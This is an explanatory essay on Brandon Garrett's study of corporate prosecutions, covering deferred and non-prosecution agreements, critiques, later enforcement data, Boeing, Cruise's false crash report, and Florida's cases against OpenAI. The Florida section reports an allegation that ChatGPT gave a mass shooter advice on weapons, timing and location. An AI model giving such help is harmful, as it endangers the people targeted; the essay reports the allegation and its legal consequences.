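# Brandon Garrett's "Too Big to Jail" and Corporate Accountability for AI Harms

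## What Garrett found about corporate prosecutions up to 2014

Critics call a company "too big to jail" when it is so large that prosecutors will not risk convicting it. The phrase became common in December 2012, when the US Justice Department settled a criminal case against HSBC, an international bank based in London. HSBC admitted violating US sanctions and laws against money laundering. Prosecutors said the bank's conduct had helped launder at least $881 million in drug proceeds, Courthouse News reported.

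According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and accepted an outside monitor for five years. It also paid $665 million in civil penalties. In exchange, prosecutors suspended the charges and agreed to drop them if the bank kept its promises. Lanny Breuer, who announced the deal for the department, said that HSBC had replaced virtually all of its senior management. But no court convicted the bank, and prosecutors charged none of its employees.

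Brandon Garrett, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, had been collecting deals of this kind for years when his book *Too Big to Jail: How Prosecutors Compromise with Corporations* came out in 2014. He also wrote a short summary under the same title, which begins with HSBC. Garrett points out that a money-laundering conviction could have ended the bank's right to operate in the United States, and that Breuer said openly that he did not want "to bring HSBC down". The bank's shares rose when the deal was announced.

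Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a case might damage the national or even the world economy. Lascoumes (2018), in *Grandes entreprises, petits arrangements*, a French review of Garrett's book, treats that statement as a summary of the "too big to jail" doctrine. But in a May 2014 video message, Holder said there was no such thing as too big to jail. Garrett's book tries to determine from actual cases whether some companies are too big to jail, and it covers drug makers, oil companies and manufacturers as well as banks.

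### How one employee makes a company guilty

Under US federal law, a company can commit a crime through any of its employees. The Supreme Court approved this rule, called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), for criminal cases in 1909. Garrett (2018) explains in *International Corporate Prosecutions* that prosecutors need only show that someone working for the company committed a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee need not be senior. Neither a written policy against the conduct nor a direct order not to do it is a defence. If a sales agent bribes a customs officer to get a shipment through, the employer is guilty of bribery, even if the agent mainly wanted the commission.

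Most crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge. A company has no mind of its own, so an employee must have had that state of mind. Garrett (2015) writes in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* that prosecutors can charge a corporation if and only if an employee committed a crime. Every corporate settlement therefore implies at least one individual offender, whether or not anyone ever names that person.

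Garrett knows of no broader standard in the world. Taken literally, it would let prosecutors convict a great many large companies, so in practice prosecutions depend on how they use their discretion. Under Justice Department guidelines, which date from 1999, prosecutors must weigh several factors, none decisive by itself. These include the seriousness of the offence, how far it had spread through the company, and the company's record, cooperation and compliance programme. They also include collateral consequences, the harms that follow a conviction beyond the sentence, such as the loss of a licence, government contracts or jobs.

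The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the usual reason given for taking collateral consequences seriously. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, after it destroyed documents about its client Enron. The fine was only $500,000, but clients left, thousands of people lost their jobs, and almost nothing remained of the firm by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

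### Agreements and guilty pleas

Prosecutors already had a model for punishing without convicting. In the 1930s, Brooklyn tried a scheme that let juvenile first offenders avoid a record by behaving well for a time. Prosecutors apply the idea to companies in two ways. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), they file charges in court but suspend them, and the court dismisses the case if the company keeps to the terms. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they file no charges and no judge is involved. HSBC's 2012 deal was a DPA.

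| | NPA | DPA | Guilty plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | None | Prosecutors file it, then suspend it | Prosecutors file it, and it ends in a conviction |
| Judge | No role | Keeps the inactive case on the docket, with little say over terms | Accepts or rejects the plea and passes sentence |
| Admission | Company normally accepts responsibility | Company normally accepts responsibility | Company formally pleads guilty |
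| Fine | Negotiable, and often zero | Negotiable, and often zero | Part of the sentence |
| Reform | A term of the deal | A term of the deal | Can be a condition of probation |
| Monitor | In a minority of deals | In a minority of deals | Possible, with the court supervising probation |

These deals are unusual in criminal law because they require reform. Garrett (2007) named the practice in *Structural Reform Prosecution*. Prosecutors use the threat of conviction to make a company change its management, compliance or business practices. The changes can be extensive. In 2005 KPMG, another large accounting firm, avoided a conviction over fraudulent tax shelters by closing its entire private tax practice and taking on a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission as independent monitor. A monitor is an outsider who checks that a company carries out the reforms it promised. Some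 terms had little to do with the crime. For example, the New York Racing Association agreed to install slot machines at its tracks because state officials wanted the revenue for schools.

Prosecutors typically decide on their own whether a company has breached its agreement with them, and if they decide it has, they can go ahead with the case.

### What the database contains

Nobody in government kept a register of corporate offenders, so Garrett built one with Jon Ashley, a law librarian at Virginia. They searched court dockets and press releases, wrote to prosecutors' offices and filed freedom-of-information requests, some of which ended in litigation. The law professor Richard McAdams writes in The New Rambler's *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?* that the register contains more than 2,000 federal convictions of companies, most of them guilty pleas, and more than 300 deferred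 prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs), and that it is publicly available online.

The book's percentages are mostly based on a smaller set of 255 agreements that companies reached from 2001 to 2012, as Miriam Baer notes in her review (Baer (2015), in *Too Big To Jail*). In a later article, Garrett extends the count to 306 agreements by the end of 2014.

Garrett's collection is incomplete. In 2013 he told Corporate Crime Reporter, in *Brandon Garrett Talks Corporate Crime*, that he knew of about two dozen agreements whose text was still secret. A law school clinic sued to obtain one of them, an agreement with the ABC Tree Company, chosen because it came first in the alphabet. A bigger gap is that no public record shows how often prosecutors investigate a company and then drop the case. Garrett therefore cannot say what share of corporate crime is represented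 by the cases he describes, which ended in a deal or a conviction.

Within those limits, the number of agreements clearly grew. Garrett found 14 from before 2001, the earliest from 1992, and hundreds from later years. The increase came after the Justice Department revised its charging guidelines in 2003. Before then, prosecutors signed fewer than five a year, according to Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*.

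Guilty pleas remained far more common overall, but prosecutors treated large and small companies differently. Small companies mostly pleaded guilty. Well over half of the companies with agreements were publicly traded, and 31% were on the Fortune 500 or Global 500 list in the year they settled. Garrett said in the University of Virginia's *Law Professor's Book Takes Government to Task for Going Easy on Corporations* that the lenient deals had gone disproportionately to "the most privileged public companies". He found only four bank convictions between 2001 and 2012.

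Size was not the only factor. Foreign companies tended to plead guilty, and Garrett guesses that they may have had less to lose in the United States or may have committed worse crimes. The type of crime mattered too. Agreements were most common for fraud and foreign bribery, while environmental offenders were usually convicted. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Too Big to Jail*, a 2012 interview, Garrett said he could see nothing in the offences to justify the difference. Separate divisions of the Justice Department handled them and had developed different habits. If that is right, a large company's chance of avoiding conviction depended partly on which division handled its case.

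### How much companies paid

Lascoumes reports that 47% of the agreements from 2001 to 2012 included no criminal fine. A company that pays no fine may still pay a good deal in restitution to victims, in forfeited proceeds, or to regulators. According to the appendix to Garrett (2016), *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions*, Banco Popular de Puerto Rico paid no fine in 2003 but paid $43.2 million in other criminal penalties, while HSBC paid federal prosecutors nothing under a 2001 NPA over securities fraud. HSBC had therefore already made one such agreement by 2012.

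When prosecutors imposed fines, they were usually low by the standard of the federal sentencing guidelines, which produce a range for each offence based on factors such as the harm done, the company's size and the involvement of senior people. Only 30 of the 255 agreements showed this calculation. In those, the fine was typically at or below the bottom of the range, and in just three it was at the top. This is weak evidence about discounts in general, because the sample is small and the companies whose calculations were public may not have been typical. Garrett's complaint is partly that outsiders cannot check a discount when nobody publishes the starting figure.

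Garrett also compared payments with company size. For publicly traded companies, fines averaged 0.04% of market value and total payments to prosecutors averaged 0.09%. At those rates, a company worth $10 billion would pay $9 million in total, including a $4 million fine. These payments were small relative to what the companies could afford, but the percentages don't establish the right amount because market value doesn't measure what a company gained from its crime.

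At the same time, the largest penalties were breaking records. The average corporate fine rose from under $2 million before 2000 to over $15 million by 2010, and Garrett attributes most of the increase to a few very large cases. The number of companies that prosecutors pursued each year did not grow after 2001. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2020) reports that penalties were falling by the time it was published.

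Even the largest penalties were somewhat less severe than their totals suggest. BNP Paribas, a French bank that pleaded guilty in 2014 to evading US sanctions, paid about $4 billion to federal prosecutors and nearly $5 billion more to regulators and local prosecutors. Only $140 million of the federal payment was a fine. Nearly all the rest was forfeiture, which takes away the proceeds of a crime. The law allows a fine of up to twice the gain in addition to forfeiture.

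Garrett also looked for serious reform, which might justify light fines. The agreements lasted two years and three months on average, so HSBC's five years was unusually long. About a quarter required a monitor. Many agreements were vague about what the company had to reform. In an interview that WFDD carried in 2015, Garrett paraphrased the typical wording as "do some best practices, please". Monitors' reports almost never became public, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had changed.

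### What happened to the individuals

In a 2015 article, Garrett counted how often corporate settlements came with charges against individuals. Of the 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014, 104 (34%) came with charges against officers or employees. In the rest, companies accepted responsibility for crimes, but nobody who worked for them was prosecuted. Settlements ought to lead to individual charges regularly, since a company is guilty only if an employee is, and the companies nearly always promise to help investigators.

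Prosecutors charged 414 people and convicted 308, of whom 266 pleaded guilty and 42 lost at trial. Appeals courts later overturned nine of the convictions. Judges dismissed the charges against 52 people before trial and juries acquitted 11, so about 15% of the prosecutions failed in one of these two ways, far more than is normal in federal white-collar cases. Another 40 people were still awaiting trial, on the run or abroad.

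Only 128 people went to jail, or 42% of those convicted. The abstract of *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* gives 42% as the share of those charged, and the figure is often repeated that way, but the article's own numbers put that share at 31%. The average sentence was 18 months when people who received only probation are included, and 40 months for those who went to jail.

Most of the 414 defendants were middle managers. Sixty-seven, about one in six, were chief executives (26), chief financial officers (28) or presidents (13), and another 59 were vice-presidents. That is more senior people than the phrase "too big to jail" suggests, but it is still only 67 top executives in fourteen years, in cases where the company had usually admitted the crime.

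Garrett attributes this more to the difficulty of establishing individual guilt than to timidity. In a large organisation many people handle each decision, and few of them know enough for a prosecutor to prove intent. In the 2013 interview, he asked who should answer for a document that sixty people had dealt with. Prosecutors also depend on the company's internal investigation to learn who did what, and the executives who negotiate the settlement may have reasons to blame people below them. Sally Yates, who as Deputy Attorney General tightened the policy on individuals in 2015, warned against accepting "the vice president in charge of going to jail".

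### Repeat offenders, and a company that changed

Several banks faced prosecutors again soon after signing agreements, which suggests that the agreements had not reformed them. UBS, a Swiss bank, signed a DPA in 2009 and NPAs in 2011 and 2012, and one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty in 2013.

Outside banking, Garrett's main example is BP. An explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers, and BP pleaded guilty to violating the Clean Air Act and paid a $50 million fine. Five years later, its Deepwater Horizon oil platform exploded, killing 11 workers and causing a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes, and was fined $1.256 billion.

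Garrett holds up Siemens, by contrast, as a "role model". The German engineering company had run a worldwide bribery operation with an annual budget in the tens of millions of dollars. In 2008 it pleaded guilty and paid $1.6 billion to American and German authorities. It then replaced its leadership and rebuilt its compliance system under a monitor.

These two cases are limited evidence about DPAs because both companies pleaded guilty. A conviction did not prevent BP's second disaster. Siemens had a huge penalty, new management and close outside supervision as well as a conviction, and it is impossible to tell from one company which of these changed its conduct.

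### Garrett's remedies

Garrett would keep deferred prosecution agreements but make them rare. He thinks prosecutors should normally seek a guilty plea from a company that has committed a serious crime. In *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions*, a response to the Justice Department's 2015 policy changes, he argues that they should not use non-prosecution agreements, with rare exceptions. Where an agreement is justified, he wants it to be stricter than those he read, with a fine large enough to deter, specific reforms instead of general promises, and harsher treatment for repeat offenders. McAdams, in The New Rambler, doubted that Garrett's evidence could show that existing penalties were too low.

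Garrett's other proposals mostly concern judicial oversight and public disclosure. At the time of the book, no judge had rejected a DPA. Garrett wants judges to review the terms before approving them and to call companies back to report on progress. He also wants monitors to be more common and to answer to the judge. At present, the company usually hires the monitor, and the reports go to prosecutors in confidence. He thinks the agreements should be public, and, as The National Memo's *Book Review* notes, so should the calculation behind each fine and regular reports on compliance.

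The HSBC case later provided some support for this. John Gleeson, the judge in the case, insisted on hearing how the reforms were going, so the public learned about a monitor's findings that would normally have stayed private. Several years into the agreement, the monitor found that compliance was still far from adequate and that parts of the bank had resisted the changes. Gleeson ordered the release of the full report in January 2016, and the order went to appeal.

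Garrett proposes using the case against a company to help prosecute the individuals responsible. A company would qualify for a DPA only if it helped to identify them, and prosecutors would have longer to bring charges in complex cases, which can take years to investigate. He opposes creating new crimes of financial negligence to catch executives. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, thinks prosecutors should concentrate on individuals and leave companies alone. Garrett replies that a convicted manager can rarely compensate the victims and cannot change how the company works.

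## Objections to the book and the record from 2015 to 2026

Most reviewers accepted Garrett's data but questioned his conclusions. Richard McAdams's review in The New Rambler made the broadest objection. Garrett complains that nobody knows how much corporate crime there is or how companies respond to punishment, and also that prosecutors are too lenient. McAdams thinks these complaints are "at war with one another", because Garrett cannot establish that prosecutors are too lenient without the knowledge he says is missing.

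### Can anyone say that penalties are too low?

A penalty deters a crime if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain. A $100 million penalty would deter a $20 million fraud if prosecutors caught one such fraud in three, but not if they caught one in ten. Nobody knows how often prosecutors catch corporate crime, so nobody can calculate the right penalty. McAdams suspects that corporate crime has not declined, but he calls this speculation. He points out that prosecutors might even be doing too much.

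McAdams also thinks Garrett is wrong to concentrate on fines. Companies also pay restitution, forfeiture, regulatory penalties and civil damages, and regulators can revoke a licence or bar a company from government contracts. BP's second disaster would be better evidence of leniency if Garrett had compared what BP saved by neglecting the rules with everything it paid afterwards. The book reports many of these other payments, but McAdams finds no method in it for deciding how much is enough.

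To show that a deal was too soft, Garrett would need to know what the government would have got without it. A prosecutor who wants a guilty plea, a bigger fine and deeper reform has to give something up, because the company can always go to trial. Prosecutors may have traded away convictions for larger payments or for help against employees, and they may have spent the time they saved on harder cases. Even a low fine doesn't necessarily show leniency, because prosecutors who took on riskier cases would have to settle some of them for smaller fines.

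This objection seriously weakens Garrett's claim that penalties were too lenient, but not his complaints about secrecy, which McAdams endorses, or irregularity. Outsiders still can't tell why one company gets an agreement and another a conviction, or how much a previous offence counts. McAdams also shares Garrett's worry about cronyism. As a federal prosecutor, for example, Chris Christie gave his former boss John Ashcroft a monitoring job worth tens of millions of dollars. Garrett's comparisons between companies also hold up fairly well, because they don't depend on knowing the ideal fine. Small companies usually plead guilty and large ones often don't, although the large ones may have offered more in exchange.

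In a 2015 review, Miriam Baer argued that Garrett seems more concerned with what companies deserve than with preventing crime. If prevention were all that mattered to him, he would not mind whether a company paid a criminal fine or a civil penalty. His reforms could weaken prevention, since prosecutors who spend longer in court over each deal have less time to investigate other companies. Baer also found a gap in Garrett's figures on individuals. Morgan Stanley reported one of its own executives in 2012 and prosecutors never charged the bank, so his count of settlements misses a case in which cooperation worked.

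In a second review, *Too Vast to Succeed*, Baer (2016) objected to Garrett's reliance on judges, who might end up supervising companies indefinitely with few limits on what they could order. She advised, "Do less so that you can enforce more". She proposed defining corporate crime more precisely, reducing the collateral consequences of an indictment and restricting the reforms a judge can impose. If an indictment did less collateral harm, prosecutors would have less reason to avoid one.

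### Individuals or companies

Judge Rakoff would prosecute the senior people responsible for a crime rather than the company. He argues in The New York Review of Books that when a court punishes a company, most of the harm falls on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. Most US states already limit corporate guilt, roughly, to crimes that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated.

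Rakoff also doubts that agreements can reform a company. He says nearly every large company already has a compliance programme, and questions why a more expensive one should succeed where the first failed. His example is the drug company Pfizer, which settled cases over illegal marketing at its subsidiaries in 2002, 2004 and 2007, and promised better compliance each time. In 2009 it paid $2.3 billion over similar conduct, which by then had spread to the parent company. By Rakoff's account, prosecutors never charged a senior executive.

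Garrett argues that "neither individuals nor corporations should be left off the hook". He thinks individual cases cannot replace company cases, and his own figures show that prosecutions of individuals failed unusually often, so charging only people would leave some crimes unpunished. Pfizer's record is strong evidence that repeated agreements can fail, but weaker evidence for Rakoff's alternative, since nobody tried sending the company's executives to prison.

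### Why a protected company may not cooperate

In a 2019 Yale Law Journal article, *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail*, Nick Werle used an economic model to work out when a company would have reason to hand over its guilty employees.

He starts with an imaginary bank that can earn $500 million from an illegal service, with a 10% chance of getting caught. A $5 billion fine would cancel the expected profit. But regulators believe that a fine of $2 billion or more would endanger the financial system, and the bank's managers know it. The expected fine is therefore at most $200 million (10% of $2 billion), which leaves an expected profit of at least $300 million and gives managers who don't fear prison a reason to break the law.

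More generally, if a crime does harm H and the government detects it with probability σ, penalties must total H/σ for the expected penalty to equal the harm. Managers can pay only so much, and politics limits how much the government will take from a company that is too big to jail. When these two limits add up to less than H/σ, fines alone cannot deter the crime, and only the threat of prison can make up the difference.

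The same limit affects cooperation. In simplified notation, the company's gain from stronger internal controls that report crimes to the government is:

σF − R − (1 − σ)M − C

F is the fine if the government discovers the crime itself, and R is the reduced fine if the company reports it. M is the punishment of the managers, which matters to the company because it has to pay them more to take that risk. C is the cost of the controls, adjusted for how likely a crime is. In the bank example, staying silent costs the bank $200 million on average, so reporting makes sense only if R is well below that. If the crime is so serious that even the reduced fine reaches the political limit, F and R are equal. The result is then negative no matter how likely detection is, and the company gains nothing by handing over its employees.

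This partly answers McAdams, because in that extreme case the conclusion doesn't depend on the unknown detection rate. But it does depend on the limit being real and on managers knowing roughly where it lies, which is hard to prove for any particular company. One of Werle's examples has also turned out to be weaker evidence than it seemed. Standard Chartered, a British bank, signed a DPA in 2012 over sanctions violations. In 2014, prosecutors reopened the case to examine whether the bank had disclosed everything, and the bank accepted a three-year extension without paying more. But in April 2019 it agreed to pay US and UK authorities more than $1 billion over further sanctions violations, and prosecutors extended the DPA again.

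The model gives some support to both Garrett and Rakoff. A company would never pay for controls that expose its own staff if it faced no corporate liability, and managers of a protected company can treat fines as a business cost if they face no threat of prison.

Werle thinks prosecutors settle too early because a settlement suits both sides. Prosecutors get a large fine and publicity, while the company ends an investigation that might have reached its executives. The company's lawyers often run both the internal investigation and the defence, and they may have little reason to look further than the government asks. He wants prosecutors to do more of the investigating themselves, threaten managers with prison, and insist on structural reform and an independent monitor when a company is too big to jail.

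He also drafted a bill that would ban corporate NPAs and require a judge to approve every corporate DPA. The judge would check that the stated facts supported the charge and that the deal served the public interest. Prosecutors would need evidence against at least one person before announcing a settlement, since a company is guilty only through an employee's actions.

Judges have little of this power now. One trial judge rejected a DPA with Fokker Services, an aerospace company, partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals. An appeals court overruled that decision in 2016. In 2017 another appeals court reversed Judge Gleeson's order to release the HSBC monitor's report. It held that judges cannot supervise a DPA's implementation without clear evidence of misconduct by prosecutors. Garrett's hope for closer judicial oversight therefore depends on Congress.

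### Fewer cases of any kind

The longest series of later figures comes from *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. It combines the US Sentencing Commission's count of successful corporate prosecutions with the group's own count of DPAs and NPAs, which the group calls leniency agreements. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

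| Presidential term (by fiscal year) | Prosecutions | DPAs and NPAs | Agreements as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, first | 455 | 7 | 2% |
| Clinton, second | 1,001 | 6 | 1% |
| Bush, first | 820 | 14 | 2% |
| Bush, second | 800 | 102 | 11% |
| Obama, first | 673 | 133 | 17% |
| Obama, second | 647 | 182 | 22% |
| Trump, first | 442 | 137 | 24% |
| Biden | 382 | 74 | 16% |

Garrett was writing while agreements were multiplying. Even then, they did not simply replace prosecutions. Between Clinton's second term and Obama's second, prosecutions fell by 354 while agreements rose by only 176. The main trend since then has been towards fewer cases of both kinds. *Federal Data Shows Steep DOJ Enforcement Drop in Fiscal Year 2024* (Claypool, 2025) gives the yearly figures behind the table. Agreements peaked at 73 in 2015 and were down to 17 in 2024, when prosecutions fell to 80, the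 lowest number in three decades.

The comparison with Clinton's second term makes the decline look especially steep, because that term was the peak. Biden's total of 456 is close to the 462 in Clinton's first term. McAdams's objection also applies here, since a falling count could mean less enforcement or less crime. Public Citizen blames lenient policy. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies in these cases, suggests that years of spending on compliance have reduced the number of systemic investigations, but neither organization has a measure of the underlying crime.

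Large and small companies are still treated differently. Of the companies prosecuted in fiscal 2024, 72% had fewer than 50 employees, while Public Citizen lists Morgan Stanley and eBay among the companies that got agreements. But the very largest cases have moved in the direction Garrett wanted. According to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), every settlement since 2022 with criminal penalties and forfeiture of $1 billion or more has included a guilty plea.

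Two law firms published different counts of corporate resolutions for 2025. Gibson Dunn found 74, down from 104 in 2024, while Paul, Weiss found 34. Gibson Dunn counted eight DPAs and six NPAs, and Paul, Weiss counted three and five. Most of the gap is in guilty pleas, of which Paul, Weiss counted 21 and Gibson Dunn, by subtraction, about 56, probably because Gibson Dunn included more routine pleas from local prosecutors' offices, which took part in 85% of its cases. Gibson Dunn's total fell 29% from 2024, and the money recovered fell from about $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion, though the firm says the total did not depart dramatically from earlier years.

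Common Dreams reported that the Wall Street Journal had counted 12 corporate guilty pleas and at least six DPAs for the year by July 2026. That pace is close to the one Paul, Weiss found for 2025 but far below the one Gibson Dunn found, so it's unclear whether enforcement has fallen further.

Not every part of the Justice Department has pulled back. Its Fraud Section indicted three companies in 2025, after 15 years without indicting any, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Reuters' *2025 DOJ Criminal Division Fraud Section year in review* (2026) describes the section's activity as largely in line with 2024. But the government has also dropped many cases it inherited. Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* counts 205 companies that had benefited by October 2026. Many of those cases were not criminal. In an earlier tally, Public Citizen's *Canceled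 Corporate Enforcement* (2026), only 53 of the actions, a third of the total, belonged to the Justice Department.

### The Justice Department's current policy

In March 2026 the Justice Department issued its first corporate enforcement policy for all its criminal cases. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the new policy replaced nearly all the separate policies of the department's divisions, except the one on antitrust. Like those policies, it encourages companies to report their own crimes.

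The Criminal Division had set out its own terms for leniency in May 2025. According to Gibson Dunn, the division will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company normally gives up its profits from the crime. A company that narrowly misses these conditions usually gets an NPA of less than three years, with no monitor and 75% off the bottom of the fine range. Prosecutors should impose monitors only when necessary, and the division imposed none in 2025. It also ended several existing agreements early, including one with the medical-waste company Stericycle, which the Wall Street Journal later included among companies with DPAs in its 2026 count.

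The policy is clearer about what a company gains by reporting itself, which addresses one of Garrett's complaints. It does the opposite of what he proposed on monitors and NPAs. It also seems unlikely to persuade the bank in Werle's example to report itself, because the bank would have to surrender a certain $500 million to avoid a 10% chance of paying $2 billion.

The 2025 guidance comes close to Rakoff's view in one respect, because under it prosecuting individuals will often be enough, with civil or administrative penalties for the company. For example, MGI International, a plastics distributor, reported its own tariff evasion and avoided charges, while its former chief operating officer agreed to plead guilty, according to Paul, Weiss. Nobody was convicted in the case of Cognizant, a technology company. It avoided prosecution in 2019 for alleged bribery in India, and the department dropped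 its case against the executives in April 2025, according to Public Citizen.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about how MCAS worked, keeping information about it out of pilots' manuals.

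In January 2021, Boeing signed a three-year DPA in which it accepted responsibility for a crime by its employees. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal fine. The agreement did not require a monitor, and prosecutors said senior management had not facilitated the deception. The only employee to face trial was Mark Forkner, who had been the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

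Relatives of the dead asked Judge Reed O'Connor to reopen the agreement. He ruled that they were legally crime victims and that the department should have consulted them, but decided in 2023 that he had no power to change the deal. In January 2024, days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The department later alleged that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to maintain an adequate compliance programme, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024, which a judge has the power to do. He objected to the court's small role in choosing and supervising the monitor, and to the use of diversity criteria in the selection.

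The Justice Department then switched to a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), which needs no judge's approval. The 2025 deal replaced the proposed monitor with an "independent compliance consultant". Gibson Dunn compared the terms with those of recent monitorships. Boeing chooses the consultant, subject to the department's approval, and they write the work plan together. The consultant serves for two years, while monitors usually serve for three. Boeing can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, whereas companies with a monitor must adopt recommendations unless they successfully contest them.

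The department still needed O'Connor's permission to dismiss the original charge. He granted it in November 2025, writing that he did not believe the dismissal served the public interest but that the law gave him no basis to refuse. Relatives of the victims challenged his decision in a federal appeals court.

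## How cases against AI developers have gone since 2024

The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company that belonged to General Motors, is the clearest test of Garrett's pattern on an AI developer. In November 2024, Cruise signed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) with federal prosecutors over a crash in San Francisco. Since then, states have brought the most important cases against AI developers. Most are civil suits, and the main target is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

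### Cruise's false report

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its system did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*), Cruise employees described the crash the next morning on a call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but that part failed to play. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the report had to cover what happened after the impact. Cruise gave NHTSA the video the same day, but it never corrected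 the report and omitted the dragging from another one ten days later.

Prosecutors charged Cruise with filing a false record to obstruct a federal investigation, not over the driving. That made the case legally simple, because people had written the report and respondeat superior makes a company liable for what its employees do. Boeing's charge also concerned what employees told a regulator rather than the crashes.

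Garrett's data end in 2014, so the comparison below is not his.

| | Agreements in Garrett's data | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | None in 47% of them | $500,000 |
| Length | Two years and three months on average | Three years |
| Monitor | In about a quarter | None announced; Cruise reports to prosecutors once a year |
| Reform | Often vague | A safety compliance programme |
| Charges against individuals | In 34% of cases | None announced |

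Cruise fits the pattern well. Its $500,000 fine was small for a company owned by General Motors. Garrett found that fines for publicly traded companies averaged 0.04% of market value. At that rate, $500,000 would be the fine for a company worth $1.25 billion, a small fraction of General Motors' value. As in many of Garrett's cases, a regulator collected more than the prosecutors did. Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*, and had lost its operating permits for a time.

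Arthur Andersen's fine for obstruction in 2002 was also $500,000, but the conviction ruined the firm. Cruise avoided a conviction and had already resumed supervised driving in Phoenix and Dallas when it signed the agreement. General Motors still ended Cruise's robotaxi programme weeks later, in December 2024.

Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings, sharing some privileged documents, and making sure that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Those employees' only known punishment was losing their jobs. There may have been a good reason for that, since a jury might well doubt that people who handed over the video meant to hide what it showed. The agreement was due to run until November 2027.

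### Florida's investigation and lawsuit

Florida is attempting to hold a company criminally responsible for what its chatbot told a user, which is much harder. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT gave specific advice on weapons, timing and location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

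In Florida, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes Uthmeier saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". But ChatGPT is neither a person nor an employee, so its advice doesn't make OpenAI guilty the way a sales agent's bribe makes an employer guilty. Prosecutors would probably have to show that people at OpenAI had the necessary mens rea.

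The subpoena suggests they are looking for such people. It covers two years of policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, with the date of every change. It also covers charts showing OpenAI's executives and managers on three dates, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT. Uthmeier said his decision on corporate charges would depend on what the documents showed.

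In The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), law professor Matthew Tokson said that a clear case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk and perhaps did not take it seriously enough. He said liability without such documents is possible in theory but difficult in practice. The article quotes Garrett, now at Duke University, only on the general point that "the burden of proof is higher" in criminal law, where prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. He did not say whether OpenAI would be the kind of company he wrote about in 2014.

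OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility for it (Fortune, 2026). In June Florida said its investigation was ongoing, and it has announced no charges since. In September Attorney General Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy, 2026). The proposal suggests that he is not confident in the existing law.

His civil case has moved faster. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman in state court. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims in the complaint, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state wants damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations, but 100,000 violations would mean up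 to $1 billion.

Chief executives are rarely named as defendants. Garrett counted only 26 among 414 defendants. But Altman faces a civil claim, so he could lose money but not go to prison.

OpenAI says its models repeatedly encouraged the people involved in the shooting cases to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals. It also says it cooperated with the police, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. In October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product. A ruling that ChatGPT isn't a product would not bind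 Florida's own courts, but it would help OpenAI against the state's strict-liability claim.

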